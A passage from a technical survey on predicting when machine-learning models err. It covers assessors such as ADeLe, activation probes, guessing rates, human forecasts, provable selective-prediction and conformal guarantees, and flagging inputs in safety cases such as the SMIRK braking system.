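The first three rows and the last come from the preprint. The published supplement gives almost identical averages for the demand levels (0.838, 0.811 and 0.747) and adds the single difficulty rating. On familiar tasks, the demand levels were no better than the fine-tuned model at ranking questions, but their calibration error was much lower (0.011 against 0.043). On new benchmarks, the demand levels had a clear advantage. The embeddings used there came from GloVe, an old method that represents each word separately, so newer embeddings might do better.

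The embedding predictor's AUROC of 0.48 could result from leaving out whole benchmarks, rather than from misleading features. Leaving out an easy benchmark lowers the model's average success rate on the remaining ones. An assessor that extracts no useful signal from the new questions and predicts roughly this average will therefore predict less success on easy benchmarks than on hard ones. Its AUROC then falls below 0.5 when the results are pooled.

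o1's AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.71, which would matter a good deal in practice. If the reliability scores of right and wrong answers followed two bell curves of equal width, flagging the lowest-scoring 20% of questions would catch roughly 60% of o1's errors at an AUROC of 0.85, but only about 40% at 0.71. GPT-4o's AUROC fell much less, from 0.88 to 0.83. Most of the models with large falls were reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering.

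Zhou and colleagues give two explanations for the fall. The 20 benchmarks often make quite different demands, so leaving one out can remove a whole region of the demand space from the training data. Also, too few of the questions are hard for the strongest models, which still succeed fairly often at level 5. More varied and harder questions could fix both problems, and Zhou and colleagues expect that this would bring performance on new tasks up to the level for familiar ones, though they have not yet shown it. Current models are much stronger than o1, so the shortage of hard questions is probably worse for them.

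Other limits would remain. Two phrasings of a question usually get the same demand levels, even if the model answers only one correctly. Errors in grading and rating also add noise that no assessor can predict.

Much of the predictive power is available without the detailed scales. Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5. On held-out benchmarks, this rating alone predicted success about as well as the fine-tuned model and scored only 0.05 below all 19 features. An assessor that used only atypicality, volume and unguessability scored 0.74 on familiar tasks and 0.64 on held-out benchmarks. The result on familiar tasks suggests that question format and length explain many successes on current benchmarks. An assessor with six features did nearly as well as one with all 19, scoring 0.81 on familiar tasks and 0.74 on held-out benchmarks.

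GPT-4o was the most predictable of the tested models, whether GPT-4o itself, DeepSeek-V3 or a small Llama model rated the questions. This makes it less likely that GPT-4o came out as the most predictable because it rated highly the questions it found hard. With DeepSeek-V3 as the rater, the averages were almost the same as with GPT-4o.

Some of the published commentary comes from people involved in the work. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a favourable post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is by a secondary author of the paper, who warns that this probably biases the assessment. *ADeLe*, a summary by Microsoft, whose researchers helped develop the method, gives an accuracy of about 88% on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. That figure may be a mislabelled AUROC, which is not a share of correct predictions. The preprint's AUROCs for these two models were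 0.882 and 0.870 on familiar tasks, close to the 88%, and 0.852 and 0.843 on held-out tasks. Even if 88% is an accuracy, always predicting success for GPT-4o would be right on 71% of the questions. The preprint compares the demand levels with other assessors and with average accuracy, but not with the models' own confidence, which was hard to beat in tests of distance scores.

### Scoring the model and its assessor together

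PredictaBoard, a benchmark by Pacchiardi and colleagues, ranks pairs of models and assessors. For a given error tolerance, it reports the "predictably valid region", the largest share of inputs that the operator can accept while keeping the error rate on those inputs within the tolerance.

In the earlier example with ten ranked inputs, accepting the top six gives an error rate of 17% among accepted inputs, and accepting any more raises it above 20%. At a tolerance of 20%, the region is therefore 60% of the inputs. At tolerances of 10% and 5%, it is only 30%, because the fourth answer is wrong. The region for a model and its assessor can be larger because the model is more accurate, the assessor is better, or the model's errors follow a clearer pattern.

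At loose error tolerances, the assessor may not matter. For example, o1 is 84% accurate on the ADeLe collection, so it could accept every question and stay within a 20% tolerance. PredictaBoard also averages the accuracy on accepted inputs over all thresholds, which is essentially one minus AURC.

The benchmark contains the graded answers of 41 models to 11,383 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Assessors learn only from MMLU-Pro. The out-of-distribution test uses the results of 38 of the models on 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. An assessor that does well on this test has found patterns in the model's errors that hold beyond MMLU-Pro.

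### Probes on activations before the answer

An operator with access to a model's internals can use its activations as features. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues did this in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (February 2026). Their probes take the activations at one layer, at one of the last tokens of the prompt. These tokens are fixed markers that mark the start of the model's reply, so by then the model has processed the whole question but written nothing. Each probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, with weights fitted to graded answers by logistic regression. The researchers chose the layer and token position that worked best on validation data.

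The table shows how well the probes predicted success. In mathematics, success means that the most common of five answers was right, and the AUROC is an average over the MATH, GSM8K and AIME 2025 benchmarks. In code, success means that at least one of five programs was right. GPT-OSS-20B is an open-weight OpenAI model with an adjustable amount of reasoning.

| Model | Subject | Success rate | Probe AUROC |
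|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics | 83% | 0.80 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | Mathematics | 87% | 0.78 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium | Mathematics | 91% | 0.70 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high | Mathematics | 92% | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Code | 15% | 0.90 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | Code | 77% | 0.71 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high | Code | 79% | 0.69 |

In mathematics, the probes did better than a predictor based only on the words in the question, which scored 0.72 for the Qwen model and 0.58 to 0.68 for GPT-OSS. In code, much of the signal was in the question itself, and word frequencies alone reached about 0.85 for the small models. The code results also don't measure how well a probe would predict whether a single program works, which an operator who runs the model once needs to know.

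More reasoning made success in mathematics harder to predict, though the average of 0.64 is uncertain. GPT-OSS with high reasoning got 28 of the 30 AIME 2025 questions right, so one of the three AUROCs in that average depends on only two failures. When a small neural network replaced the linear probe, the scores did not decline steadily but were 0.79, 0.67 and 0.76 at the three levels of reasoning.

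A larger test supports the trend. On 2,975 problems from the AMC, a mathematics competition for secondary schools, the correlation between the probe's predictions and GPT-OSS's success rate fell from 0.58 to 0.50 and then 0.40 as reasoning increased. Part of this decline may come from the measurement. With five attempts per problem, the success rate can take only six values, and it varies less across problems as the model solves more of them every time. The probe also predicts before the model answers, so it can't use anything the model works out while reasoning, which probably matters more when the reasoning is longer.

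### Human difficulty and model difficulty

The AMC problems come with difficulty ratings based on the results of the students who sat the competition. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained separate probes on the same activations to predict these ratings, and the predictions had correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 with the ratings for every model and level of reasoning. The probes for the models' own success rates reached correlations of only 0.40 to 0.64. The activations therefore predict how hard people find a problem more accurately than they predict whether the model will solve it.

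The correlation between the students' ratings and the difficulty that the probe predicted for the model fell from about 0.65 to 0.45 as GPT-OSS reasoned more. At every level of reasoning, the probe was better than the students' ratings at predicting which problems GPT-OSS would fail. The model also wrote longer chains of thought for problems that people find hard, even when it could solve them reliably, so a long chain of thought is a poor sign that the answer is wrong.

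This divergence may explain part of ADeLe's weaker results for reasoning models. Its levels are based on how many people could answer a question, which may become less informative as models solve more of what people find hard. If so, adding harder questions to the collection would not fully restore the AUROC. Nobody has tested this directly. ADeLe still predicted o1's successes well on familiar benchmarks, so its scales remain relevant to reasoning models.

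Little is known about whether a probe transfers to a new domain. Lugoloobi and colleagues did not test whether a probe trained on mathematics works on code, or the reverse. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that probes trained on trivia transferred to other factual questions but not to school mathematics. Without better evidence, an operator should train and check a separate probe for each kind of task.

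Probe predictions can also determine which model handles an input. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a probe for each of several models and sent every problem to the model with the highest value of p − λc, where p is the predicted chance of success, c is the model's relative cost, and λ is the weight given to cost. On MATH, this routing matched the 92% accuracy of GPT-OSS with high reasoning at about 70% lower cost. The savings depended on how well the probes separated successes from failures.

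### Models' forecasts of their own success

A model can also be used to predict its own success, without an outside predictor. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) tested two ways of doing this. The first was prompting the model for the probability that a proposed answer was true, which is the P(True) score described earlier. The second was training the model to estimate, from the question alone, its chance of answering correctly. The second method in effect makes the model its own assessor. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe its results as satisfactory overall but poor on new kinds of task, a weakness it shares with other assessors.

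Later models can still struggle to forecast success before answering, as Claude Sonnet 4.6's results in mathematics showed.

When a model answers a question or declines to, it also makes an implicit forecast of whether its answer would be correct. One measure of this choice is the guessing rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers and declined questions.

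Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. If the first has a guessing rate of 60%, it answers 24 of the other 40 wrongly and declines 16, so about 29% of its answers are wrong. If the second has a guessing rate of 5%, it answers only two wrongly, or about 3% of the answers it gives. Real models also differ in accuracy, so guessing rates alone don't show which model's answers are more reliable.

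The guessing rate resembles the missed-error rate, with the model's refusal to answer as the flag. But it ignores questions that the model declined and could have answered. A model that declines everything is useless but has a guessing rate of zero, so the rate has to be read alongside accuracy.

If Kalai and colleagues are right that benchmarks reward guessing, how often a model guesses depends on what its developers aim for as well as on how much it knows. The developer has already chosen the threshold at which the model refuses to answer, but an operator who has a numerical score can choose a threshold based on how serious an error would be.

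### Human forecasts

Users often judge from experience whether to trust a model with a task. The studies that Pacchiardi and colleagues review suggest that people are bad at this. In *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (2024), Nicholas Carlini invited people to predict which questions GPT-4 would answer correctly, and they did only slightly better than guessing.

Vafa and colleagues (2024) studied how people form expectations about where a model will succeed. After seeing some of a model's answers, people tended to overestimate how well it would do on other questions, especially with larger models in settings where errors have serious consequences. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the best model is the one whose successes people can predict most reliably, which need not be the most accurate one.

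One reason for these misjudgements is that people expect a model that solves a hard problem to solve easier ones of the same kind. In a 2024 study, Lexin Zhou, who also led the ADeLe paper, and other colleagues found that this expectation was often wrong, because a model's success on hard questions did not guarantee success on easy ones in the same domain. They also found that people's predictions became less reliable as models became more capable. Lugoloobi and colleagues' newer results are consistent with this, although they used students' results and did not ask anyone for a forecast.

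Seeing the model's answer does not necessarily help in judging whether it is correct. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people language models' explanations for their answers. People could not reliably tell from the explanations which answers were right, even when the model's internal probabilities were well calibrated. Longer explanations made people more confident, whether or not the answer was correct.

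## What can be guaranteed about accepted inputs

The reliability scores described so far are supported by test results, such as an AUROC on a particular benchmark, but not by a proof that they will work on new inputs. Other methods have proven guarantees, which range from no errors on accepted inputs to a limit on the average error rate. Every guarantee depends on assumptions about the inputs or the correct rule.

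### Agreement of every consistent rule

Suppose inputs are numbers from 0 to 1, and the designer knows that the correct rule labels inputs at or above some threshold t as positive and the rest as negative. The training data contain negatives at 0.2 and 0.4 and a positive at 0.7, so any t above 0.4 and up to 0.7 fits them. All these thresholds label every input up to 0.4 as negative and every input from 0.7 on as positive, so the learner accepts those inputs. The thresholds disagree between 0.4 and 0.7, so the learner flags inputs in that range.

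The true threshold is one of the thresholds that fit the data, so any answer they all agree on is correct, and no accepted input can be misclassified. If new inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, 70% of them are accepted.

In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) proved for general classes of rules that no other strategy that guarantees zero errors can accept more inputs than this one. When two rules that fit the training data disagree on an input, either could be the true one, so a strategy that accepts the input cannot rule out an error. The disagreement scores described earlier approximate this test by comparing a few fitted models instead of all the rules that fit.

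The guarantee of zero errors holds even for inputs that an adversary chooses, but it fails if the true labelling rule is outside the assumed class. If only inputs from 0.6 to 0.8 are positive, a threshold still fits the three training examples perfectly, and the learner still accepts everything from 0.7 up as positive. It is then wrong on every input above 0.8, which is 29% of the inputs it accepts, and these errors cannot be detected from the training data.

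A designer who allowed for any interval of positives would have avoided these errors. But the learner would then have to flag everything above 0.7, and the acceptance rate would fall from 70% to 40%. If the designer allowed for every possible rule, the learner could accept only the training inputs.

### How many inputs the strategy accepts

The acceptance rate depends on where new inputs come from. If they come from the same source as the training data, the rate for thresholds rises quickly as the training set grows. A new input falls in the gap only if it is the largest negative or the smallest positive among all the inputs, old and new. With m training examples, the chance of this is at most 2/(m + 1), so a learner with 99 examples flags at most 2% of new inputs on average.

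For a class of N rules, El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the acceptance rate is at least

1 − (N ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

With 1,000 rules, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the guaranteed acceptance rate is 93%. With only 1,000 examples, it is 30%. Ordinary learning accepts every input, and its corresponding bound depends on ln N instead of N. With the same 10,000 examples, that bound limits the error rate to about 0.1%. Removing those remaining errors with certainty could therefore mean flagging up to 7% of inputs.

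For infinite classes, the acceptance rate can be zero no matter how much training data there is. El-Yaniv and Wiener show this for straight-line boundaries in a plane, with inputs on two arcs that bulge towards each other. A label is certain only inside the polygon whose corners are the training points on one arc. Every new point on that arc lies outside the polygon, so some line that fits the training data misclassifies it. They also prove that a useful acceptance rate is guaranteed if the inputs instead come from a mixture of Gaussian distributions.

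*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) describes a property of the class, its star number, that determines whether the share of flagged inputs is certain to shrink towards zero, whatever the source of the inputs. This guarantee requires a finite star number. The star number is the largest number of inputs for which, starting from one rule in the class, you can change the answer on any one input alone by switching to another rule in the class. It is 2 for thresholds and infinite for straight lines in a plane.

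Even when infinitely many rules fit the training data, checking whether they all agree on a new input can be easy. For linear boundaries, one adds the input to the training data as a positive and tests whether a linear boundary can still separate the two classes, then repeats the test with the input as a negative. If separation is possible in both cases, the rules that fit the training data disagree about the input.

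### Learning one input at a time

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, give a guarantee that limits how often a learner says "I don't know", even when an adversary chooses the inputs. The learner receives inputs one at a time and must either answer accurately or say "I don't know", after which it sees the correct answer. With N possible rules and no noise, it says "I don't know" at most N − 1 times, because each time it can eliminate at least one rule.

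In one example, a regular at a bar starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another regular, the peacemaker, is there too. With ten regulars, there are 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker. After it has output "I don't know" at most 89 times, the learner can predict whether any of the 1,024 possible groups will fight.

A learner that must never be wrong may have to say "I don't know" very often, even when the rule it is learning is simple. For example, a rule might give a positive answer only if certain yes-or-no features are all present. With 40 features, such a learner may have to say "I don't know" about a million times, while a learner that is allowed to guess makes at most 41 mistakes. This framework also assumes that the true rule belongs to a known class. *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (2011) calls this assumption a major limitation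 and tries to relax it.

For image recognition, nobody can write down a class of rules over pixels that is certain to contain the true rule. *Selective Prediction from Agreement* (Khosravani, 2026) instead keeps a trained network's representation fixed and considers only the final classification step. It allows only classifiers in which a class's margin (its score minus the highest score of any other class) changes by a limited amount per unit of distance in representation space. Suppose every allowed classifier gives a labelled cat image a "cat" margin of at least 2, and margins change by at most 4 per unit of distance. At a point 0.3 away, the "cat" margin is at least 2 − 4 × 0.3 = 0.8, so every allowed classifier answers "cat".

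With labels for 50 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, Khosravani could certify that the allowed classifiers agree on up to 14%, 51% or 80% of the images, depending on how the method chose the 50. This doesn't guarantee that the classifiers are correct, because they might all be wrong about a dog whose representation lies among those of cats.

### A limit on the accepted-error rate

Operators who can tolerate some errors may prefer a guarantee that does not depend on a class of rules. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes their goal as accepting as many inputs as possible while keeping the accepted-error rate within a target. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) showed how to guarantee such a limit for any trained network and any reliability score:

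1. Collect graded inputs from the same source as future inputs, and do not use them in training.
2. For a candidate threshold, count the accepted inputs and the errors among them.
3. Use the binomial distribution to compute an upper confidence limit on the accepted-error rate.
4. Search for the threshold that accepts the most inputs while keeping this limit within the target. Use a stricter confidence level for each candidate, because trying many thresholds makes it more likely that one looks good by luck.

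Suppose a threshold accepts 600 of 1,000 graded inputs, and the model is wrong on 12 of those 600, or 2%. If the operator chose the threshold in advance, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate for accepted inputs is about 3.2%. If the operator tried ten thresholds, the limit is about 4%. On ImageNet, Geifman and El-Yaniv guaranteed an error rate of at most 2% on accepted images, with 99.9% confidence, while accepting almost 60% of the images. They counted an answer as right if the true class was among the network's top five.

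The guarantee holds even if the score is poor, but the operator then has to flag more inputs to meet the target. It doesn't apply if future inputs come from a different source. It is also an average over accepted inputs, so a 2% error rate could mean 20% errors in a group that makes up a tenth of the accepted inputs and none in the rest.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, gives each input a set of possible answers and guarantees how often such sets contain the correct one. With 99 graded inputs for calibration and an error target of 10%, the usual version works as follows:

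1. Choose a score for how badly an answer fits an input, such as one minus the probability that the model gives the answer.
2. Compute this score for the correct answer to each of the 99 calibration inputs, and sort the scores.
3. Take the 90th smallest as the cut-off, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90.
4. For a new input, include every answer whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

If the new input comes from the same source, the score of its correct answer is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. For 90 of those ranks, the score is no higher than the cut-off, so the set contains the correct answer with a probability of at least 90%. This holds for any model, though a bad model produces larger sets. If the cut-off is 0.8, the set includes every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.2. A photograph with probabilities of 0.55 for cat, 0.35 for dog and 0.10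 for fox then gets the set {cat, dog}.

The 90% is also an average over possible calibration samples. For a particular sample of 99, the true rate typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points.

An operator can use the sets as a flag by accepting only inputs whose set contains a single answer, as Khosravani did for one of the rival methods. But the 10% error target applies to all inputs together, not to the accepted ones alone. If half of the inputs have single-answer sets and all the errors fall among them, the error rate among accepted inputs is 20%.

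The average can also hide the failures that matter most. Suppose 90% of inputs are familiar and 10% are unfamiliar. If the answer sets contain the correct answer for every familiar input and for no unfamiliar one, they still meet the 90% target.

### No such promise for each single input

A 90% guarantee at every input would rule this out, but Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that no useful method can provide one without assumptions about the data. If inputs vary continuously, the calibration data almost certainly contain neither a new input nor anything in a small enough region around it. Changing the correct answers in that region to anything else would almost certainly leave the calibration data the same. A method that guarantees 90% there, whatever the source of the data, must therefore include each possible answer at least 90% of the time. For numerical answers, its intervals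 would be infinitely long on average.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2021) considered a weaker guarantee, that the answer sets are right for at least 90% of every group that makes up at least a tenth of the inputs. One way to achieve this is to raise the overall target to 99%. Errors then affect at most 1% of all inputs, so even if they all fall in one such group, the sets are still right for at least 90% of it. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better, so the guarantee requires much larger answer sets.

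The guarantee is easier to provide for a few groups chosen in advance, by calibrating separately on each. This requires graded examples from every group, so it cannot cover a kind of input that nobody foresaw.

### Learning with arbitrary test inputs

Guarantees for inputs from a new source are possible if the learner sees those inputs, without their answers, before deciding which to accept. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gave the first guarantees of this kind for classes as basic as intervals. The correct rule must belong to a known class and stay the same, but the test inputs can come from anywhere. One of the paper's examples is a system trained to detect abnormal lung scans using scans made before COVID-19.

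The learner needs the test inputs because an adversary who finds a single error can repeat it indefinitely. If the learner has already decided to accept that input, every copy becomes another error. A large cluster of such copies is visible in the unlabelled test set. The algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a model h on the labelled examples.
2. Search the class for a rule that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the test inputs still accepted.
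3. Flag every input on which that rule and h disagree.
4. Repeat until no rule in the class disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the test inputs.

The true rule is in the class and fits the training examples. If h were wrong on accepted inputs that made up more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, the true rule would disagree with h on all of them, so the search would continue. Each round flags more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there can be at most 1/ε rounds. Rejectron ignores disagreements that affect few test inputs, so it can work even when the strategy that requires every rule to agree would have to flag everything.

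With n training examples and n test inputs, the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ for

ε = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. At most a fraction 2ε of future test inputs are both accepted and wrong, and Rejectron flags at most a fraction ε of inputs from the training source. For d = 10, a million examples of each kind and δ = 0.05, ε is 3.4%. The VC dimension of modern neural networks is far too large for the formula to give a useful figure. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that the combined rate of errors and flags cannot in general shrink faster than √(d/n), so halving it takes about four times as much data.

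The limit of 2ε is a share of all test inputs, so it does not directly limit the accepted-error rate. With ε at 3.4%, up to 6.8% of test inputs can be accepted errors. If Rejectron accepts only a tenth of the test inputs, 68% of those could be wrong without breaking the guarantee. The number of flagged test inputs has no fixed limit either, because inputs that do not resemble the training data may all need flagging.

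In a small experiment, Goldwasser and colleagues trained a classifier on lower-case handwritten letters and tested it on a mixture of lower-case letters and capitals. A variant of Rejectron that does not use labels kept accuracy high and flagged mostly capitals. They warn against using the method where uneven flagging would do harm. For example, a face classifier trained mainly on light-skinned people could flag dark-skinned people far more often. Its developers should collect more varied data instead.

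### The cost of computing it

Rejectron's search step has to find the rule with the fewest errors on a dataset, which can be very hard. In *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024) point out that all earlier algorithms for this problem could take exponential time even for a single linear boundary. They gave the first algorithms that run in time polynomial in the number of features for a fixed error target ε, provided the training inputs follow a known distribution such as a Gaussian. With p features and noise-free labels, learning a linear boundary takes time p^O(log(1/ε)). With noisy labels, the exponent grows roughly as 1/ε⁴, which is 10,000 for an error target of 10%, so this version is only of theoretical interest.

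A less demanding approach is to accept or reject a whole test set at once. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) requires that the model's error rate on the new source be at most ε if the procedure accepts the set, and that the procedure almost always accept sets drawn from the training source. The paper's basic method compares averages of products of features, such as the average of x₁x₂, between the new inputs and the training source, and rejects the set if any of them differ noticeably.

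This approach runs in reasonable time for some classes of rules, including linear boundaries through the origin, but Klivans and colleagues proved that others require exponential time. The basic test can also reject a whole set of inputs because of a tiny, harmless shift, though Goel and colleagues' algorithms tolerate small shifts. When no rule in the class is right on both sources, the error guarantee must include a term for the best rule's combined error on the two. Nobody can measure that term without labelled examples from the new source.

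*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends Rejectron to systems that take a sequence of actions. The learner imitates an expert, using recordings of both situations and actions in one environment. For the new environment, it has recordings of only the situations the expert encountered, like dashcam footage without the steering commands. The learner follows one policy that fits the demonstrations and stops as soon as any of a small set of other policies that also fit them would act differently.

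The number of recordings needed does not grow directly with the length of the sequence, whereas applying Rejectron separately to each step would multiply it by the square of the length. The guarantee limits the loss only up to the moment the system stops, so it does not cover what happens after a car stops in a fast lane instead of pulling over safely.

### When unfamiliar inputs can be detected at all

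To detect inputs from a new source, a learner trained only on familiar inputs must tell them from unfamiliar ones. This does not require a class of rules for the task itself, but no detector can be right every time if both sources can produce the same input. A detector that uses only a network's representations has the same limit if the representations of the two sources overlap, as those of cats and dogs did in the earlier example.

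Fang and colleagues (2022) showed that out-of-distribution (OOD) detection can be impossible even under fairly strict conditions. They conjectured that it is learnable whenever a class simple enough for ordinary learning contains a perfect detector. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) disproved this in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, using a class of rules that each accept every point in an interval except one. All the unfamiliar inputs may be at that point, which cannot be found from any sample of familiar inputs. A detector that flagged every point not seen in training would catch them, but it would also flag nearly all future familiar inputs.

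Garov and Chaudhuri also proved that when a share α of inputs is unfamiliar, every detector has a worst case in which its expected error rate is at least α(1 − α), even though the sources of familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. If α is 10%, this minimum is 9%, barely better than the 10% error rate from flagging nothing.

Their positive results need further assumptions. The last column of the table below shows when one can know in advance how many training examples will be enough. In the other cases, the learner can detect when it has enough, but there is no upper limit on how many it may need.

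| Assumption about the two sources | Detection learnable? | Sample size known in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | Not in general | No |
| A known minimum distance between them | Yes | If the familiar region has a known maximum width |
| No overlap, and one source's density changes smoothly at a known maximum rate | Yes | If the familiar region has a known maximum width |
| No overlap, and the familiar region is convex (has no dents or holes) | Not in two or more dimensions | No |
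| The same, and the familiar inputs have a probability density | Yes | No |

If the minimum distance between unfamiliar inputs and training examples is known, the detector can accept every input within that distance of a training example. This rule resembles the nearest-neighbour score, but an operator who chooses the distance from familiar data alone has no guarantee that unfamiliar inputs are that far away.

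### What each guarantee assumes

The table sorts the guarantees by the three main assumptions.

| Guarantee | Same source as training or calibration data | Truth in a known class of rules | Access to unlabelled test inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors where all consistent rules agree | Only for the acceptance rate | Yes | No |
| Limited accepted-error rate | Yes | No | No |
| Conformal answer sets | Yes | No | No |
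| Few accepted errors on arbitrary test inputs | No | Yes | Yes |
| Limited error rate on an accepted test set | No | Yes | Yes |

Access to test inputs is the easiest condition to meet if decisions can wait for a batch. Whether the true rule belongs to the assumed class is the hardest to check, because a wrong rule can fit the training data perfectly, as the threshold did when the true rule was an interval. For a large neural network, this leaves mainly the two guarantees that assume the same source. An operator can look for signs that the source has changed, but cannot in general confirm that it has not. Klivans and colleagues note that even in simple cases, the number of samples needed to test whether two distributions are close grows exponentially with the number of features.

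## Input flagging in safety cases for systems with a defined task

A guarantee about accepted inputs concerns one model and one source of data, but before a braking system or a hospital robot goes into use, someone has to judge whether the whole system is safe enough. Safety engineers set out the grounds for that judgement in a safety case, usually defined as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for one stated use in one stated environment. *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (Ryan and McDermid) starts from this definition.

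A safety case begins with a broad claim, such as "the car brakes for pedestrians in its path". Engineers break it into narrower claims about the radar, the camera, the model and the brakes, until they can support each one with evidence such as test results or inspection records. In the argument, they explain why the evidence supports the narrow claims and why these together establish the broad one.

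A flag fills a gap in the evidence about the model. Tests can't show that a neural network is right on every input, so the safety case claims instead that a flag catches the inputs the model gets wrong and that a fallback makes them safe. With illustrative figures, the argument runs:

1. People use the system only in its stated operating domain.
2. In that domain, the model is wrong on at most 1% of inputs.
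3. The flag catches at least 90% of these errors, early enough for the fallback to work.
4. The fallback handles flagged inputs safely, including those flagged by mistake.
5. Errors in use resemble the errors in the tests.

If all five premises hold, at most 0.1% of inputs are accepted errors. The safety case must still show that this rate is tolerable. A system that handles a million inputs a day could make 1,000 accepted errors a day, though many might be harmless.

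### The stated domain and the learned one

SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary for driving automation, defines the operational design domain as the conditions in which a system is meant to work, including places, times of day, weather, traffic and types of road. Some limits are easy to enforce with a thermometer, a clock or a map. Ryan and McDermid point out that this approach suits conventional machines, because engineers can build the parts to work throughout the domain and a human operator understands its limits much as the designers do.

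Neither condition holds for a learned model, which takes arrays of numbers as input. Ryan and McDermid show a picture in which an object detector labelled street art on a building as a bus. They also cite the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated car repeatedly changed its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle and did not warn the distracted safety driver.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review from the University of York, gives the example of a traffic-sign reader built for European roads. A Chinese sign is outside the stated domain, and keeping the car in Europe deals with it. Two other kinds of failure can occur inside the domain. The training data may contain too few examples of a rare European sign for the model to learn it. The model may also fail to learn a sign because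 its developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. The input flag has to catch both kinds of failure, so developers must test it on errors inside the domain as well as on inputs from outside it.

Ryan and McDermid propose examining the trained model to find out where it works, and designing detectors and other safeguards to cover the gaps. Engineers would retrain only when a gap poses a serious risk that they can't reduce more effectively in another way. Ryan and McDermid are unsure how feasible this is. Someone has to translate the model's internal representation into terms that a safety analyst can use, and each retraining may move the gaps.

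### How many errors a test must contain

Suppose developers want to claim, with 95% confidence, that the flag misses fewer than 1% of the model's errors. If the flag actually missed 1% of them, the chance of it catching all of n independent errors would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 299. The developers therefore need a sample of about 300 errors, and the flag must catch all of them. If the model gets 1% of inputs wrong, finding that many errors means grading about 30,000 inputs. If the flag misses one error in the sample, they need 473 errors, or about 47,000 inputs.

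A good flag can fail this test. A flag that misses only 0.5% of errors satisfies the claim, but it has a 78% chance of missing at least one of 299 errors. Testing the flag also takes more graded inputs when the model is more accurate. At an error rate of 0.01%, collecting 299 errors takes about three million graded inputs.

Making separate claims about the model and the flag does not reduce the testing needed. If 30,000 graded inputs contain no accepted errors, the developers can conclude directly, with 95% confidence, that accepted errors make up less than 0.01% of inputs, which equals a 1% error rate multiplied by a 1% missed-error rate. They could find errors faster by testing on difficult inputs, but those errors might differ from those that occur in use.

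The errors must also be independent. A camera that takes ten pictures a second can record the same misread sign 30 times in three seconds, which is closer to one error than to 30.

The hardest premise to support is that errors in use resemble those found in testing. Suppose the flag caught every error in the test, but a tenth of the errors in use are of a new kind that it never catches. It then misses at least 10% of the errors in use, however large the test was. Conformal prediction has the same limitation.

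### False flags and the risk of the fallback

A model with a 1% error rate makes 10,000 errors on a million inputs, and a flag that catches 90% of them misses 1,000. If the flag also marks 5% of the 990,000 correct answers, it raises 49,500 false flags, more than five for every error it catches.

If the fallback fails on 1% of the 58,500 flagged inputs, it adds 585 failures to the 1,000 accepted errors, for a total of 1,585. If a stricter threshold catches 95% of errors but flags 20% of correct answers, accepted errors fall to 500, but the fallback has to handle 207,500 inputs and fails on 2,075. The total rises to 2,575, so the stricter threshold makes the system less safe, assuming that a fallback failure does as much harm as a model error.

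The safety of a fallback depends on the task. A sorting machine can set an item aside for a person to check, but in a driver-assistance system the fallback is usually the driver, who has to react at once. *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning* (Henriksson, 2023) notes that at higher levels of automation the system has to provide the fallback itself, which takes much more testing before a manufacturer can accept responsibility for it.

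### SMIRK

The most complete public example of such a safety case is for SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents the full argument, along with the system's code and data. The safety case follows AMLAS, a University of York method for machine-learning components that requires 34 documents and other items of evidence.

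The operating domain is deliberately tiny. It consists of single-lane country roads in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who moves in a straight line at a constant speed. The car drives at up to 70 km/h. Within this domain, SMIRK works as follows:

1. The radar detects an object that the car will hit within four seconds.
2. A neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian.
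3. If it finds one, an outlier detector checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data.
4. If it does, and the object also passes some common-sense rules (pedestrians don't fly, for example), the car brakes at full power.

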